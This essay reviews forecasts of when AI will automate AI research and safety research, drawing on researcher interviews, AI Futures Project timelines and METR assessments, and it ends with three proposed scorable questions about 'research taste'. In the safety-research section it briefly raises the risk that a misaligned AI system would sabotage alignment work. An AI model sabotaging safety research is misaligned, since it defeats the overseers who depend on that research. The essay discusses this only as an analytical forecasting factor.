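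Rewards for accuracy don't fully solve this either. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a tournament that used "reciprocal scoring" for distant events, rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters will say because the outcomes won't be known for decades. This encourages careful thought, but a forecaster who shares the group's bias can still score well. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, and experts gave 2046.

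### What researchers told interviewers

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how far AI would automate their work over the next five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which might automate half or more of their work. Two expected only a modest effect, and one of the eight called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four were in between. According to Epoch AI, the research group that published the interviews, all eight expected automation to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results.

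They said AI could not yet do more because it was unreliable, planned open-ended work badly, used long documents poorly, reasoned too shallowly and rarely produced anything new. One researcher said reliability matters so much because if an agent tests a method and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method was bad or the agent made a mistake.

What the two optimists predicted happened much sooner than they expected. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, and that staff at leading companies now delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems. So most of the eight underestimated the pace, but they seem to have been right about which work would be automated first.

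Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined replacing each employee at their company with 30 AI copies that each thought 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much labour. They guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, because experiments would still need computing power. The square-root rule from the previous section would give a factor of 30, which is higher than any of their guesses.

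The five disagreed about how much improving judgment would help. One thought that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy data limits how much anyone can improve. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so an AI system that picked more of those could make a large difference.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked about AI systems that could "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". A good coding assistant arguably met that standard even then, so agreement that such systems were coming is weak evidence about research taste.

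Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards scepticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion could harm a career.

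By September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues expected AI to automate most and possibly all AI research within a few years. The group includes academics and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They wrote that the field lacks data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The common belief that research taste will be automated last is therefore still based mainly on argument.

### Superhuman AI researchers

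The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed dated forecasts. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group forecasts the dates of two milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, which a company has when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.

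In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only small changes and felt somewhat more confident. The three methods they had used to date the Automated Coder gave similar results, which the AI Futures Project took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness.

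Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

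| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
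| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates are fairly close together, but so were the ones in August. Much of the evidence behind them also comes from Anthropic, so a mistake in measuring its progress could shift several at once. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written in February before the latest evidence, criticised the group's model because changing one poorly known parameter could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model is simpler, partly because it doesn't treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills.

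In the runs in the last row, AI's research taste typically matches a median human researcher's in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues inferred this from the pace of progress and did not test whether models choose good projects. In TASTE, a direct test of that skill, models still did worse than experienced safety researchers.

A company could also reach this milestone without having codified safety expertise. It would only need to prefer AI researchers overall, perhaps because they build better models. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system.

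### Forecasts about safety research

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research. Its author rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how clear its feedback is and how much it depends on new insights, then combined the ratings with similar ones from AI models. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 for how much automation could speed it up, and safety research averaged 5.21. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, while tests of dangerous capabilities scored 5.93. The author concluded that AI would speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it did the same for safety.

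That conclusion depends heavily on the weights. Safety loses most from its poor feedback, which averages 3.4 against 7.5, but gains almost as much from needing less computing power. The remaining gap comes mainly from safety's greater need for insight, companies' weaker incentive to automate it, and the risk that a misaligned AI system would sabotage it. The author spent about a week on the model and calls it highly uncertain.

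David Africa made more specific predictions in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (14 March 2026), which divides alignment research into four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Africa's example | Forecast | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months | AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work |
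| Open-ended technical work | Adapting a technique to a new setting | Agents handle week-long tasks by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle | Automated researchers beat people's untested ideas on well-understood failures |
| Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | AI makes people perhaps twice as productive, but doesn't replace their judgment within 18 months | METR considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful |
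| Strategic judgment | Deciding what the field should work on | Last to be automated | The best model matched researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers |

The first two forecasts look roughly on track, although AI still can't do every specified task. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

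The evidence so far also fits Africa's forecast about formalisation, but less than half of the forecast's 18 months has passed. Because the forecast is that something won't happen, it could still prove wrong at any time before the period ends in September 2027. Two of the AI Futures Project's dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher fall in July 2027, and the Conceptual Reasoning Index may approach its ceiling on judging arguments in August. Africa also described the quantitative evidence on formalisation as thin, and gave no test for whether AI had replaced human judgment.

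He named several developments that could prove him wrong. A new way to check claims about alignment would turn some formalisation into ordinary technical work. Models trained to reason on other subjects might also suddenly become good at formalisation, because what feels like taste or intuition to a person could be a search that a machine can carry out.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results.

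| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
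| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | No |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

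Todd attributes many of his errors to two mistakes. He gave too much weight to the possibility that the faster progress since 2024 would slow again. He also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Forecasts from the blog Planned Obsolescence were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue.

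*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Experts have usually underestimated the pace of progress, but people who expected very rapid progress could still overestimate it.

### Whether the error extends to judgment

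Nearly all these questions have an answer that someone can look up. Forecasters prefer such questions because they can score them, so their record contains almost no tests of whether AI can choose a good research problem or judge whether a model is safe.

Part of the error probably carries over, because forecasters who wrongly expected AI progress in general to slow down will also have set their dates for research taste too late. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics that gap turned out to be small, which weakens the argument that safety research is protected from automation because it requires originality.

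But recent AI progress in mathematics has relied on fast, checkable feedback, as Chan, Winter and colleagues explain, and safety judgment rarely gets such feedback. Owen's interviewees also correctly predicted the order of automation, though most misjudged its pace. It therefore seems reasonable to move forecasts about safety judgment earlier, but by less than the errors in forecasts about mathematics would suggest, and to widen the range of dates.

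### Researchers forecasting their own replacement

Africa describes strategic judgment as his team's core function and suspects that it will be the last thing AI automates. He also concludes that funders should invest heavily in researchers with good taste. He may well be right, but people easily see which parts of their own work a machine would miss, and they have an interest in believing that it can't replace them. This bias would lead them to predict that AI will automate taste later than it actually does.

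Other biases work in the opposite direction. The field attracts people who expect AI to advance quickly. Surgeons leave out most of their decisions when they describe an operation. Researchers who do the same may call a task routine when it requires a lot of judgment, and so expect AI to take it over too soon. The developers in METR's first trial also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

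Safety researchers may therefore expect AI to take over their routine work too early and their most valued work too late. This is only a guess, but a survey could test it by asking specialists in interpretability and in alignment theory to forecast when AI will automate each field. If each group expected its own field to be automated later, at least one group would be wrong about the order, and the size of the disagreement would roughly measure the bias.

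### Three questions about research taste

The forecast "AI will automate research taste" is too vague to score, and one remedy is to split it into smaller claims. Epoch AI's "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" lists over sixty research tasks and rates how far AI currently automates each, from 0 to 5. Forecasters could predict these ratings, but someone would still have to decide what would count as a 5 for choosing research directions.

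A forecaster whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a similar problem with "red lines", limits that would trigger action by governments or companies. The more concrete the limit, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. The following three questions are concrete enough to score, but each could resolve "yes" while models still lacked taste.

| | Agreement | Results | Delegation |
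|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2027 |
| Measure | How often a model picks the proposal that a panel of senior researchers prefers, in 300 new pairs | Average rating, from 1 to 5, of 20 finished projects that a model chose and 20 that senior researchers chose | Share of a company's new safety projects that a model chose and no person changed |
| Judge | An evaluator with no stake in the model | Reviewers who don't know who chose each project | An outside auditor with access to the company's records |
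| Threshold | At least 77% | The model's projects score at least as high | At least half, at one leading company |

A model could pass the agreement test by learning the panel's shared mistakes, or by luck. A model whose true agreement rate is 73% would reach 77% on 300 pairs about 6% of the time. If developers entered 20 such models and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 70%. The question should therefore require each developer to name one model in advance.

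The results test measures whether the chosen projects succeed, but an average can hide the rare project that matters most. Suppose all 20 of the model's projects earn a 3, while 19 of the researchers' projects average 2.8 and the last earns a 5 because it changes the field. The researchers' average is 2.91, so the model scores higher even though only the researchers found the breakthrough. Reviewers might also miss the breakthrough if its importance took years to become clear.

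The delegation question draws on a measure that Chan and colleagues proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. The answer shows what a company does when its own money is at stake. But it would be "yes" even if a model chose 60 small variations on old experiments while people chose 40 large projects that used 95% of the budget. Weighting each project by its budget would fix that, but it would not help if the company had handed over the decisions because people were too slow, without knowing whether the model chose well.

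Forecasters can allow for such failures by estimating them separately. Suppose someone gives the agreement question a 60% chance of resolving "yes", and thinks that a model that passes would have a 40% chance of really having taste. They also think there is a 10% chance that some model has taste even if none passes. Their overall estimate should be

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28.

Treating the 60% as the chance that AI will have research taste would more than double this forecaster's own estimate of that chance. Asking experts for all three numbers would also show whether they disagree about the models or about the test.
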